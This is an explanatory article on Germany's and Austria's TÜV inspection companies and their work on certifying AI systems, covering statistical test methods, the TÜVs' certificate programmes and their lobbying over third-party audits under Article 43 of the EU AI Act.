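# TÜV certification of AI and the campaign for mandatory third-party testing

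## What are the TÜVs, and how did they come to test AI?

The TÜVs are private companies in Germany and Austria that inspect, test and certify technical equipment. The letters stand for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, "technical inspection association". TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV Nord dominate the business. Smaller companies include TÜV Hessen (part of the TÜV SÜD group), TÜV Thüringen, TÜV Saarland and TÜV Austria. German drivers know the name from the licence-plate sticker that shows a car has passed its regular inspection, and many call the inspection "the TÜV". The companies also examine boilers, lifts and medical devices, often because the law requires the owner or manufacturer to use an outside examiner. Since about 2020 they have also worked on ways to test artificial intelligence.

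### From boiler owners to inspection companies

In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery, killing one man and injuring four other people. According to the anniversary article *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015), the boiler had too little water and too much pressure, and its owners had maintained it badly. On 6 January 1866 boiler owners in the region founded a society to inspect and insure their boilers. TÜV SÜD's *History* counts 22 industrialists among the founders and dates the company from that day. The idea came from England, where entrepreneurs had already set up the Manchester Steam Users Association, which TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine* describes as the first technical inspection association in the world.

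Membership was voluntary. The association employed engineers to visit members and check their boilers. Carl Isambert, who did this work for the Mannheim society, wrote that some owners awaited him "like a sick person awaits a doctor". Explosions soon became rarer, according to the history website Meile der Innovationen. Other cities copied the model, with Hamburg following in 1869 and Munich in 1870. The association that became TÜV Rheinland started in 1872 in Elberfeld and Barmen, two industrial districts of what is now Wuppertal. TÜV Austria dates from the same year.

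Until then, state inspectors had checked boilers too. The associations did the job well enough that the state gave up its own inspections, as Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* recounts. Much of the later business rests on this division of labour. The state decides what must be inspected, such as boilers, lifts and cars, and who is qualified to inspect it, while private engineers do the inspecting. As new machines came into use, the associations began inspecting those as well, and mergers among them produced today's groups.

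### Ownership, fees and competition

The operating companies are now ordinary corporations, but the old associations still own all or part of the largest ones. A registered association owns TÜV Rheinland, and an association and a foundation together own TÜV SÜD. None of the companies is a government agency, though the state of Hesse holds a stake in TÜV Hessen alongside TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland had revenue of €2.71 billion in 2024, an operating profit of about €215 million and 25,900 employees. It earned more than half of that revenue outside Germany.

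The party under inspection normally pays, so drivers pay for their cars' inspections and manufacturers pay for the certification of their products. Critics have long objected to this. The broadcaster DW, for instance, recalled newspaper reports about a hip implant that TÜV SÜD had certified for its Austrian producer.

The TÜV-Verband, the companies' political association in Berlin, sees no conflict of interest. Its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), a statement for the Bundestag's digital committee, argues that an external examiner takes no part in developing or using a product, and that the state continuously supervises the examiner's independence. The first point covers a stake in the product, but not the fee or the customer's freedom to take the next contract to a competitor. Protection against those two pressures has to come mostly from state supervision.

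The TÜVs compete with one another and with outside firms such as DEKRA, another large German testing company, and in AI this rivalry started early. DEKRA's *Artificial Intelligence* presents CertifAI, a testing venture with the accounting firm PwC, as a way to fill a gap in a fast-growing market. TÜV Saarland sells its own seal, which it advertises in *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) ("tested AI application").

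The TÜVs mostly act together in politics. According to TÜV Rheinland's entry in the Lobbyregister (2026), the Bundestag's register of lobbyists, the company's chief executive lobbies overwhelmingly in the name of trade associations. The entry lists 26 pieces of regulation that the company seeks to influence. One concerns the EU's rules for medical devices, where the stated aims include patient safety and the system of independent third-party testing. Both aims may be sincere, but every new compulsory test also brings new business to the companies that ask for it.

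### How a product reaches the EU market

To understand the TÜVs' plans for AI, a reader needs to know how EU product law works. Most of that law follows a template called the New Legislative Framework, under which a product goes through a fixed series of steps.

The first step is a law that states, in general terms, what the product must achieve. For riskier kinds of AI, these requirements cover data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An engineer cannot test for "an appropriate level of accuracy" without knowing what counts as appropriate, so the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to fill in the detail. A finished standard becomes a *harmonised standard* once the Commission has checked it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows it, the product is legally presumed to meet the corresponding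 requirement. Manufacturers may choose another route, but then it is up to them to show that the product meets the requirement. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can issue its own common specifications.

The next step is *conformity assessment*, which establishes before sale whether the product meets the requirements. It takes one of two basic forms. Under internal control (Module A), the manufacturer checks the product and keeps the documentation, without outside review. Under third-party assessment, a *notified body* examines the product, its documentation or the manufacturer's quality management, depending on the procedure. The law for each product group determines which form applies. It requires a notified body for lifts and many medical devices, but not for many everyday products.

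After a successful assessment, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. TÜV SÜD notes in its advertising that the manufacturer does this on its own responsibility, even when an outside body has examined the product. A CE mark alone therefore doesn't show that an outside body has tested the product.

The last step is market surveillance. Once products are on sale, public authorities take samples, follow up complaints and can order a product off the market. For AI, Germany is concentrating this task at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The federal government (Bundesregierung) introduced the necessary bill, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), in February, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, cleared it in July. The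 TÜV-Verband welcomed the arrangement in *KI-MIG* and called for the agency to build up its capacity quickly.

A notified body has two kinds of official approval, accreditation and notification. *Accreditation* confirms that a testing organisation is competent to do a given kind of test. The accreditation body, in Germany the DAkkS, checks the organisation's staff, equipment and working methods, and repeats the check at intervals. *Notification* is the legal act by which a member state informs the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated an organisation under a particular law. Only then may the organisation carry out assessments under that law. Because each notification is tied to a particular law, a company can be a notified body for lifts but not for AI.

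The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains the procedure for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act allows internal control for many high-risk AI systems, but *Notification* gives the impression that all of them need a notified body.

In machinery, a testing requirement was set before any body had been listed to do the testing. From January 2027, a new EU regulation requires a notified body to assess machines in which a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function. In *Einhaltung der Anforderungen von KI-Systemen (Konformitätsbewertungen)* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, the German government reported that the EU's database listed no body notified for such products as of 22 July 2025, about eighteen months before the requirement was due to begin. The government also knew of no such product that was ready for the market.

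The AI Act follows the same template but also ranks AI systems by risk. Weindauer and von Janowski (2024), in *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, count four risk classes, plus separate rules for general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. The Act bans a few practices, including certain forms of social scoring. *High-risk* systems, such as AI in medical devices or hiring, must meet strict product requirements and go through conformity assessment. Some other systems only have to meet transparency requirements. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to know that they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes hardly any product requirements on the remaining systems. The classes depend on how AI is used, so the same language model can fall under strict rules in one product and almost none in another.

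### TRUSTIFAI and the TÜV AI.Lab

TÜV Austria was the first TÜV to act. In 2020 it began developing a catalogue of test criteria with the machine-learning institute of Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, a research centre in Upper Austria. The partners tried it out in pilot projects, and on 27 July 2023 TÜV Austria and the Hagenberg centre presented a joint company, TRUSTIFAI, to test and certify AI applications. By then the catalogue had about 300 criteria on functional requirements, secure development, ethics and data protection, according to TÜV Austria's *The Seal of Quality for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

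The provincial government's press papers, Land Oberösterreich's *Österreichs erstes KI-Zertifizierungszentrum startet in OÖ* (2023), describe the commercial aims openly. TÜV Austria's chief executive, Stefan Haas, wanted a leading international position in services connected with the AI Act. He also described the catalogue as the only scheme so far to certify the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. Markus Manz, head of the Hagenberg centre, expected that a notified body would have to test high-risk applications in future. The EU adopted the AI Act eleven months later, but the final law requires an outside body in far fewer cases, which left TRUSTIFAI with a smaller compulsory market than expected.

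In Germany, the TÜV AI Lab was a project of the TÜV-Verband before it became a company. In September 2022 the TÜV-Verband told the Bundestag that the lab was working out what technical and regulatory demands AI would bring and was involved in developing test standards for safety-critical applications. Klicksafe's event notice *TÜV MeetUp* names Dirk Schlesinger, then chief digital officer of TÜV SÜD, as the lab's head.

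In October 2023 TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Nord, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen turned the lab into a joint venture, TÜV AI.Lab GmbH, with Franziska Weindauer as chief executive. TÜV Saarland and TÜV Austria are not among the owners. EUSAiR's *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH* describes the lab's mandate as translating the legal requirements into practice by developing measurable conformity criteria and suitable test methods. A company profile on Populer lists between 11 and 50 employees, while the lab's owners employ tens of thousands.

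Its owners nonetheless rely on it. TÜV Nord has pooled all its AI expertise there, according to heise online's *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs*. In the same article, Dirk Stenkamp, head of TÜV Nord and president of the TÜV-Verband, called the current excitement about AI a "marketing hype" that would not last, though he expected AI to remain important.

Much of the lab's work concerns standards. It helps draft them, and it contributes compliance requirements to EUSAiR, a European project on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision. In November 2023 it also joined MISSION KI, a German initiative to develop a voluntary quality seal for AI. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, lists itself, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC and the rival CertifAI among the other partners. Testers who help write a standard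 learn early what they will have to check, and gain some influence over it. The TÜVs are not unusual in this, since manufacturers also sit on standards committees.

The German companies did not agree on a common product until 2026. On 7 September, the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* announced a joint certification programme in its pilot phase. Later that month, TÜV Austria in effect replied with its own press release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI*, which said that companies could already get independent certification from TRUSTIFAI.

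On 26 November the heads of the German organisations formally launched their voluntary programme, which is due to enter regular operation in 2027. The pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a provider in the care sector, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. That summer, a lab described in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Jürgens, 2026) still had to work out how to tell whether an AI deserves trust.

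### "Algorithmen-TÜV" and "TÜV für KI"

German politicians and commentators were calling for software to be inspected well before the TÜVs had such a service to offer. They called the idea an *Algorithmen-TÜV*, a TÜV for algorithms, and it came out of a debate about online platforms and automated decisions that grew around 2017. That year a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag recorded that the justice minister, Heiko Maas, wanted transparency and supervision of algorithms, while the economics minister, Brigitte Zypries, wanted a digital agency to watch over the neutrality of platforms. In July Maas opened a ministry conference on algorithms with a policy speech, which the ministry (BMJV) announced as *Zusammenleben in der digitalen Gesellschaft* (2017). By May 2018 there were enough proposals for Krüger and Lischka (2018) to survey them in *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, written for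 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation.

Much of this had little to do with the TÜV companies. The federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2019), wanted supervisory authorities to have the power to examine automated decision systems completely, even those already certified. It saw no danger to trade secrets, since officials would be bound to confidentiality. Such officials would be public inspectors with rights of access, unlike a private company working under contract to the provider. Others advocated certification. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, published a white paper on when AI systems should be certified, by what criteria and through what infrastructure.

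As the debate moved from algorithms to AI, *TÜV für KI* became the new slogan, and it is just as vague as the old one. Different speakers use it to call for a state authority, compulsory audits by private bodies or a voluntary seal. There is no public authority called the TÜV for AI, and the TÜV companies have no general mandate to inspect AI systems.

On 21 September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the TÜVs' association, called for compulsory tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, before they come onto the market. It left open whether authorities or publicly commissioned independent organisations should do the testing. In June the TÜV-Verband (2026) had welcomed Germany's planned AI Security Institute, a separate, public project, and asked for close links between the institute's research and practical testing.

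## What does a TÜV test of an AI system examine?

An engineer can check a conventional program by reading its rules, but a system that has learned from data has no such rules. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that only statistical analysis can show whether such a system works well enough. TÜV Austria's method starts from the same idea. The tester draws a random sample, counts the errors and calculates how far the sample's error rate could be from the true rate. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from TÜV Austria and its research partners, describes the procedure and the mistakes auditors have found.

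TÜV Austria calls the scheme Trusted AI and divides its requirements into three pillars. The first, secure software development, covers ordinary good practice, such as training developers, patching and controlling access, and an analysis of attacks specific to AI. Auditors check only a baseline for this pillar, so a system with serious security risks needs a separate certificate under a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001.

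Under another pillar, ethics and data privacy, auditors first consider whether anyone should build the system at all. They then look at discrimination, accessibility and the core duties of EU data protection law. In practice, they often have to find out where a company processes its data and how far the system lets the company identify or track people.

The remaining pillar, the functional requirements, is the central part of the scheme and concerns whether the system does its job. Its method comes from two earlier papers. Winter, Eder and colleagues presented the first catalogue in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They printed a statement from a reviewer, who noted that it still covered only applications of low criticality and supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. Nessler and colleagues then set out the statistical core in *Functional trustworthiness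 of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023): a defined application domain, a minimum performance and a test on independent random samples. They called for European standards built around this core.

### Domain, threshold and sample

The *application domain* is the precisely described set of situations in which the system should work. The developer must specify how the data arise in use and which technical conditions an input must meet, such as the resolution of a photograph, so that an informed reader can decide whether the system suits a given machine or hospital. The definition must also include a procedure for drawing test cases at random, because the same score can mean different things under different procedures.

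The white paper illustrates this with software that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If the tester picks parts at random from production, the system can misjudge every red part and still reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly. If the tester instead picks equal numbers of each colour, a system that is perfect on blue parts still needs 60% accuracy on red ones to reach 80% overall. Both sampling methods are valid, but the first measures performance on typical output, while the second gives more weight to a rare group.

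Two careful readers of a written definition may disagree about whether a badly lit photograph belongs to the domain. Schweighofer and colleagues resolve this by relying on the understanding of an "average informed user", a standard they adapt from product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would expect. The test therefore requires judgement as well as statistics.

The next step is to set thresholds, which the white paper calls minimum performance requirements. The developer derives them from the product's purpose, legal obligations and an analysis of the possible consequences of errors. A threshold may concern accuracy, robustness or fairness. In hiring, for example, one fairness measure compares the share of applicants the system recommends from each group. Another compares these shares only among qualified applicants. A system generally cannot satisfy both, so somebody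 has to choose a measure and a limit before the test.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that the major regulatory frameworks sort AI by risk without defining "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. In TÜV Austria's scheme, the residual risk that developers are willing to bear determines how strict the statistical test is on critical points. An auditor can challenge a lax choice, but buyers cannot judge how demanding a certificate is without knowing its thresholds.

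The test cases must then be a random sample from the defined domain and new to the model. Even the development team should not be able to inspect them. Keeping test data separate is difficult. The white paper describes a well-known 2017 model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, whose developers split 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at random into training and validation data. Images of the same patient ended up in both sets, and the model learned to recognise patients. Performance fell when later versions of the work kept each patient's images in one set.

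### What a passed test proves

Suppose the threshold is 90% accuracy and the system classifies 94 of 100 test cases correctly. It does not pass under TÜV Austria's rule, which usually allows at most a 5% chance of a false pass, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well by luck about 12% of the time. If the system classifies 188 of 200 cases correctly, its measured accuracy is still 94%, but the probability of such a lucky result drops to 3.2%, so it passes.

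A system thus passes only if the test provides enough evidence that it is good, and good systems sometimes fail. One with a true accuracy of 94% would fail a 200-case test about four times in ten. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a system is bad.

For dangerous errors, the more natural threshold is an upper limit on the failure rate. The following example is illustrative and does not come from an audit. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent test cases. The probability of seeing no failure at all is (1−*p*)^*n*. If the tester does see none, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that solves

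(1−*p*)^*n* = 0.05.

To show that *p* lies below 1%, the tester needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 cases without a failure. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. As a rule of thumb, *n* is about 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many cases. A few failures weaken the result considerably. If 3 of 300 cases fail, the measured rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%.

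To pass reliably, a developer needs a system much better than the limit, or a larger sample that allows some failures. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, would get through 299 cases without a failure only about 74% of the time.

Most audits involve several thresholds, which again raises the number of test cases needed. If a system sits exactly at the limit on ten independent requirements, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false pass on each, the chance of at least one false pass is about 40%. The white paper's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten tests, the permitted error on each falls to 0.5%, and showing a failure rate below 1% takes 528 cases without a failure instead of 299.

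Testing this many cases is manageable for photographs of metal parts. It becomes expensive when a specialist has to establish each correct answer. It becomes prohibitive when society tolerates at most one failure in a million, because the system would have to pass about three million cases without an error.

### When use differs from the test

The bound holds only for the situations from which the tester drew the sample. In the metal parts example, suppose the tester examined 299 blue parts without finding an error. The failure rate on blue parts is then below 1%, with 95% confidence. Later the factory starts painting a fifth of its parts red, and the system misjudges one red part in ten. Its failure rate is now at least 2%, even if it never errs on a blue part. The bound missed this because the sample included no red parts, although the calculation was correct and the software hasn't changed.

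Schweighofer and colleagues give a general limit on the damage. Write *p* now for the domain in the test, *q* for the domain in use, and err for the average error of the model *f*. Then

|err_*p*(*f*) − err_*q*(*f*)| ≤ *d*(*p*, *q*),

where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any set of situations. In the factory, *d* is 0.2, because a fifth of the parts now belong to a group that never occurred in the test. The failure rate can rise by up to 20 percentage points, which would happen if the system got every red part wrong. A company can therefore watch the incoming data for changes even when it has no correct answers to compare the outputs with. A large shift is a warning, although it may turn out to be harmless.

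This inequality assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. If the factory's customers begin to reject smaller scratches, the error rate rises even though the photographs look the same and the distance is zero. Only new, correctly labelled cases would reveal the rise. The test result also applies only to the tested version of the model, so it doesn't cover later updates.

Auditors examine how a system handles inputs outside its domain. The company has to define unusual situations in advance, collect test data for each and show that the system detects them and falls back on a safe procedure. It must also assess how someone might attack the system with slightly altered inputs, and run current attack methods against it. In images, the alterations can be too small for a person to notice. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes a related acceptance test, which estimates how often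 a system fails within a specified range of disturbances and needs no access to the model's internals. The result covers only that range.

### What auditors look at, and what they have found

Random samples are only part of the audit. The functional requirements have 13 sections that follow the system from the first business idea to its operation, and much of the auditors' work is reading documentation and questioning design decisions. Schweighofer and colleagues call it "an illusion" to think that performance tests alone are enough. A sample can be large and correctly analysed but come from the wrong source, and only someone who traces the data back to their origin will notice.

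Several of the reported mistakes are of this kind. Companies trained and tested systems on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intended to sell them across Europe. Others simulated difficult operating conditions by putting filters over ordinary images, so the system was never trained or tested on the real conditions. Some put frames from the same video into both the training and the test data. Others normalised the whole dataset before splitting it, which leaked information about the test data into training.

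Developers also made mistakes in judging their results. Some drew conclusions from test sets that were too small to support them. Some reported only accuracy, which can hide a failure to find the rare cases that matter. Others examined unusual cases and found systematic weaknesses, but disregarded them because the overall score looked good enough. Auditors also found projects in which a few simple rules from an expert would have solved the problem without machine learning.

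In the white paper, Schweighofer and colleagues are also sceptical of methods meant to explain a model's decisions. Such a method may reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark in the image, but they know of no current method that can establish that a model relies on the right features. They therefore use explanations to look for faults and not as grounds for trust.

These findings are plausible and specific, but they come from the tester itself, which does not report the number of audits, how often each mistake occurred or the share of systems that failed. They show what an outside examiner can catch, but not how often an audit prevents harm, which would require following certified and uncertified systems in use. When presenting the white paper, TÜV Austria (2025) spoke of a decisive step for the safe use of AI in medicine, industry and mobility. But according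 to the white paper itself, the scheme is neither accredited nor the assessment that the AI Act requires, and general-purpose models without a specific intended use are left for future work.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the method. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the catalogue behind the 2021 paper was not public, so other auditors could not use it for certification. The 2025 white paper explains the statistics and summarises the 13 sections but does not give the full list of criteria. TÜV Saarland has published an outline of the requirements for its own seal, starting with whether the product counts as AI and whether the law bans its use.

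A buyer can infer from a Trusted AI certificate that independent auditors examined a particular version of a system and found that it met set thresholds in a described domain. To use this information, the buyer needs the domain definition, the thresholds and the sample size. The measured performance does not carry over if the buyer's situation lies outside the domain.

### The German companies' three certificates

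The TÜV AI.Lab developed the German joint programme, which has a different structure. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes three certificates that a company can choose separately, depending on how its system is used and the risks involved.

*AI Core Check* covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk class. A buyer can infer that an outside examiner found these requirements met, but not that the system makes few errors.

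For *AI Risk Coverage*, the examiners assess the risks of a specific use and check, through documents and on-site visits, how the provider limits them. This gives a buyer useful evidence that the provider has taken care to put safeguards in place and that someone has checked them, but it does not show how well the system performs when tested.

*AI Assurance* adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected inputs. Of the three, it comes closest to TÜV Austria's approach. A system that copes well with unexpected inputs may still treat two groups of people differently, so a buyer can rely on the result only for the properties the examiners tested and needs to know which ones they tested.

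Before the launch, Rhein-Zeitung's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026) presented the programme as help for people who worry about whether it is safe to give an AI sensitive data and whether its answers are right. Correctness is hard to certify. For a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, a tester would first have to define the range of questions and then establish the correct answer to each one in the sample. In describing the three levels, Hesse does not promise a measured rate of correct answers.

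The police of Baden-Württemberg and two companies, Phnx Alpha and CoPilot Pflege, took part in the pilot phase. In September the TÜV-Verband still expected to offer the certificates from the end of 2026. In November it declared the pilots successfully completed, which could mean that the three systems passed or only that the procedure was workable.

Hesse's published description gives the names and scope of the certificates and lists the partners, but it includes no thresholds, sample sizes or test results and does not show which partners belong to which level. In late November, the experience from the pilots had yet to be incorporated into the final criteria, so the catalogue that future customers will have to meet was not settled. For the police especially, results would matter to people who are not party to the contract and cannot choose another provider.

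### TÜV SÜD's marks and ISO/IEC 42001

TÜV SÜD also sells its own certification marks, including one for AI that the AI Act treats as low-risk, in areas such as building automation, retail robots and logistics. According to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*, the testers use a programme specific to each application and consider energy efficiency, robustness, data handling and functional safety. Its example is a group of mobile robots that coordinate their routes through a factory.

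The mark is voluntary. A buyer can infer that the product passed TÜV SÜD's test programme for its type, which is more than the law requires of such products. "Low risk" is the product's legal category, which applied before any testing, so it doesn't show that the robots rarely collide.

In an *Attestation of Conformity*, TÜV SÜD states that it found certain listed requirements met. A buyer may rely on the attestation for those requirements and for the product or version it names. It is easily confused with the manufacturer's own EU declaration of conformity, but it does not replace that declaration or, where the law requires one, an assessment by a notified body.

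An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning how it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. Auditors check whether the organisation has the processes this international standard requires and follows them. They do not measure the accuracy of each product, so a certified company can still sell a model that performs badly.

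Product and management-system certificates differ less in practice than on paper, because product audits also rely heavily on documents. Fresz, Brajovic and Huber (2025) summarised two earlier studies of how practitioners develop and certify safe AI, and concluded that certification will rest mainly on analysing the processes companies use to create their systems. They found formal verification and methods for explaining AI helpful, but not a full solution. The emphasis on processes makes sense because no practical test sample covers every rare failure, and a company with sound processes is more likely to notice and repair one.

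When the white paper appeared in 2025, the accredited certification schemes for AI mostly covered management practices or individual aspects of performance. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute this to the pace of research, which makes it hard to fix technical tests in a standard. A buyer could therefore find an accredited certificate that involved no measurement of the product, or a product test without accreditation, such as TÜV Austria's. A buyer who sees only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can infer that the supplier manages its AI work in an orderly way, but still has to ask for test results for the system itself.

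## When does the law require an outside audit, and what did the TÜVs ask for?

The AI Act requires an outside audit for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring and lending, the provider checks its own system. The TÜV-Verband had asked for an audit by a notified body in every high-risk case. Lawmakers rejected this main demand but accepted several smaller ones.

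Article 43 of the AI Act sets out when an outside audit is required. The EU amended the article in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the changes in a marked-up version of the Act entitled *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### The routes through Article 43

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. The first is biometrics, which covers recognising people at a distance, sorting them by bodily features and inferring their emotions. A provider of such a system may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. If neither exists, or if the provider has followed only part of a standard, it must use a notified body, because it would otherwise both interpret the requirements and assess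 its own compliance with them.

The provider can normally pick any notified body. But if the system is meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The TÜVs therefore can't carry out this audit for a police face recognition system.

In the other seven areas, which include education, employment and credit, providers use internal control. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Under Annex VI it makes three checks:

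- that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
- that the technical documentation shows the software to be compliant;
- that the development process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation.

The documentation must cover the test methods and the measures of accuracy and possible discriminatory effects, and include signed and dated test reports. The company chooses the measure of fairness and decides whether that choice was appropriate. It then signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. No outsider has to look at the test results before an employer uses the software to reject applicants.

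Under some exceptions in the Act, the company may even conclude that its software is not high-risk. It then registers this conclusion in the database and skips the conformity assessment.

AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure in that product's law. For example, if the EU's medical device rules require a notified body to assess software that marks suspected tumours on scans, the same assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, including the manufacturer's quality management. The manufacturer signs a single declaration for both laws. A certificate for AI in a product lasts at most five years, compared with four for an Annex III system.

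The tumour program and the recruitment program are both high-risk and may use similar technology, but only the tumour program gets an outside audit. This is mostly because older product law already provided for notified bodies for medical devices but had nothing comparable for recruitment.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The manufacturer can still do this for a product with high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements. Under the amended article, a high-risk AI component does not by itself require an outside assessment.

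A system needs a new assessment after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count, including those that happen as a system continues to learn after sale.

The Commission can also extend outside audits to the other seven areas by delegated act, without reopening the law. It has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The decision to let providers assess their own hiring and credit systems is therefore easier to reverse than most of the Act.

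### What a notified body may inspect

In the full audit set out in Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access, remotely if necessary, to the data used for training, validation and testing.

The body can demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, it has to carry out adequate tests itself. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and made a reasoned request. Trade secret law still applies.

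If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the training data are the problem, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. After approval, the body audits the provider periodically, has access to the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may run additional tests. The main parts of this procedure, including access to data and models and the follow-up audits, also apply to AI in products.

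These powers are considerable, but the procedure starts with documents. TÜV Austria's testers draw their own sample, but a notified body does not have to if it finds the provider's tests convincing.

### What the TÜV-Verband asked for

The TÜV-Verband's main demand did not change while the EU negotiated the Act. In September 2022 it told the Bundestag that a notified body should examine every high-risk system before sale, including those in public services. It proposed deleting internal control even from the biometric route. Its *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) repeated the main demand in July 2023, when Parliament and Council began their final negotiations.

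Besides citing the examiner's independence, the TÜV-Verband said its members knew from other products that manufacturers often lack the skills or equipment for a complete check. It also pointed out that the law already requires outside assessment of some products, such as lifts. And it expected independent testing to make "AI made in Europe" a selling point.

The comparison with lifts is fair, but it doesn't settle whether hiring software should need an outside audit, because the same body of product law leaves many products to internal control. The claim about manufacturers' skills is plausible, but the association gave no figures to support it.

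The association also thought the Act would miss too many products. Under the drafts, AI in a product counted as high-risk only if the product already needed an outside assessment. An AI toy that did not need one would therefore be exempt from the high-risk requirements, however risky the AI made it. The association wanted the EU to review the older product laws with this in mind.

Access to the system was another point of dispute. According to the TÜV-Verband, a notified body usually needs data such as the source code and the training data. It considered the limits on access in both negotiating positions unjustified, since testing bodies already have strict duties to protect trade secrets. The final text gives testing bodies much of the data they wanted, but Annex VII does not mention source code and allows access to the trained model only as a last resort.

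The association also objected to Parliament's plan to let providers opt out of the high-risk class by notifying an authority, because it feared they would use the opt-out to evade the rules for that class. The final Act also has an opt-out, which requires registration but not a decision by an authority.

The result came close to what the association wanted on other points. In 2022 the Czech presidency of the Council proposed dropping the requirement for a new assessment after a substantial modification. The TÜV-Verband opposed this, and the requirement stayed in the law. The association also supported Parliament's four-year limit on certificates, which now applies to Annex III systems. It argued that success in a regulatory sandbox should not count as proof of conformity. Under the current law, notified bodies must take a sandbox report into account favourably, but the system must still undergo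 assessment.

### "Paper audits" and public inspectors

TÜV Austria was less concerned with who does the audit than with what the audit contains. Its November 2023 position paper, *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems*, rejected purely document-based reviews of risky AI and called for statistical tests on independent random samples as the binding core of every conformity assessment.

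It accused the European standards committees of abandoning real performance guarantees because they considered such guarantees unrealistic and too complex. It warned that the committees' vague definition of representative data could lead two testing organisations to reach different verdicts on the same system.

This objection also applies to the TÜV-Verband's demand. If a notified body only reads documents, making its audit compulsory adds an independent review of the paperwork without any independent measurement. Annex VII allows notified bodies to take measurements, and requires them to when the provider's tests are inadequate, but this falls short of what TÜV Austria proposed. TÜV Austria recommended its own catalogue as a basis for regulation, so it was also promoting a product.

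In 2019 the consumer federation vzbv called for public inspectors, who could step in at any time. With the hiring software, an official could examine the system after applicants complained, whatever the company or a private tester had concluded before sale. A law could provide for these inspections as well as the check the TÜV-Verband wants on each high-risk system before it reaches the market.

### Cost, delay and a shortage of auditors

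When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that AI was changing quickly and that expertise in auditing it was only starting to develop. It therefore preferred internal control before sale and strong supervision afterwards. Industry opponents of compulsory audits also pointed to the cost and the delay before a company could sell its product.

Parliament used the argument about expertise again in 2023, when it wanted providers of foundation models, large models that other companies build on, to evaluate them internally. The TÜV-Verband replied that full test tools did not exist because there were no specific legal requirements or standards to test against. The providers had the same problem, so the lack of tools was no reason to leave the evaluation to them. The association suggested transition periods in which standards organisations and testing bodies could develop the methods.

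This is a good answer to the claim that providers are better placed to judge. It is a weaker answer to the worry about too few auditors, because providers can start their own tests without waiting, but a compulsory audit stops sales until an auditor is free. Capacity is still an open question under Article 43, which requires the Commission to consider it before extending the audits.

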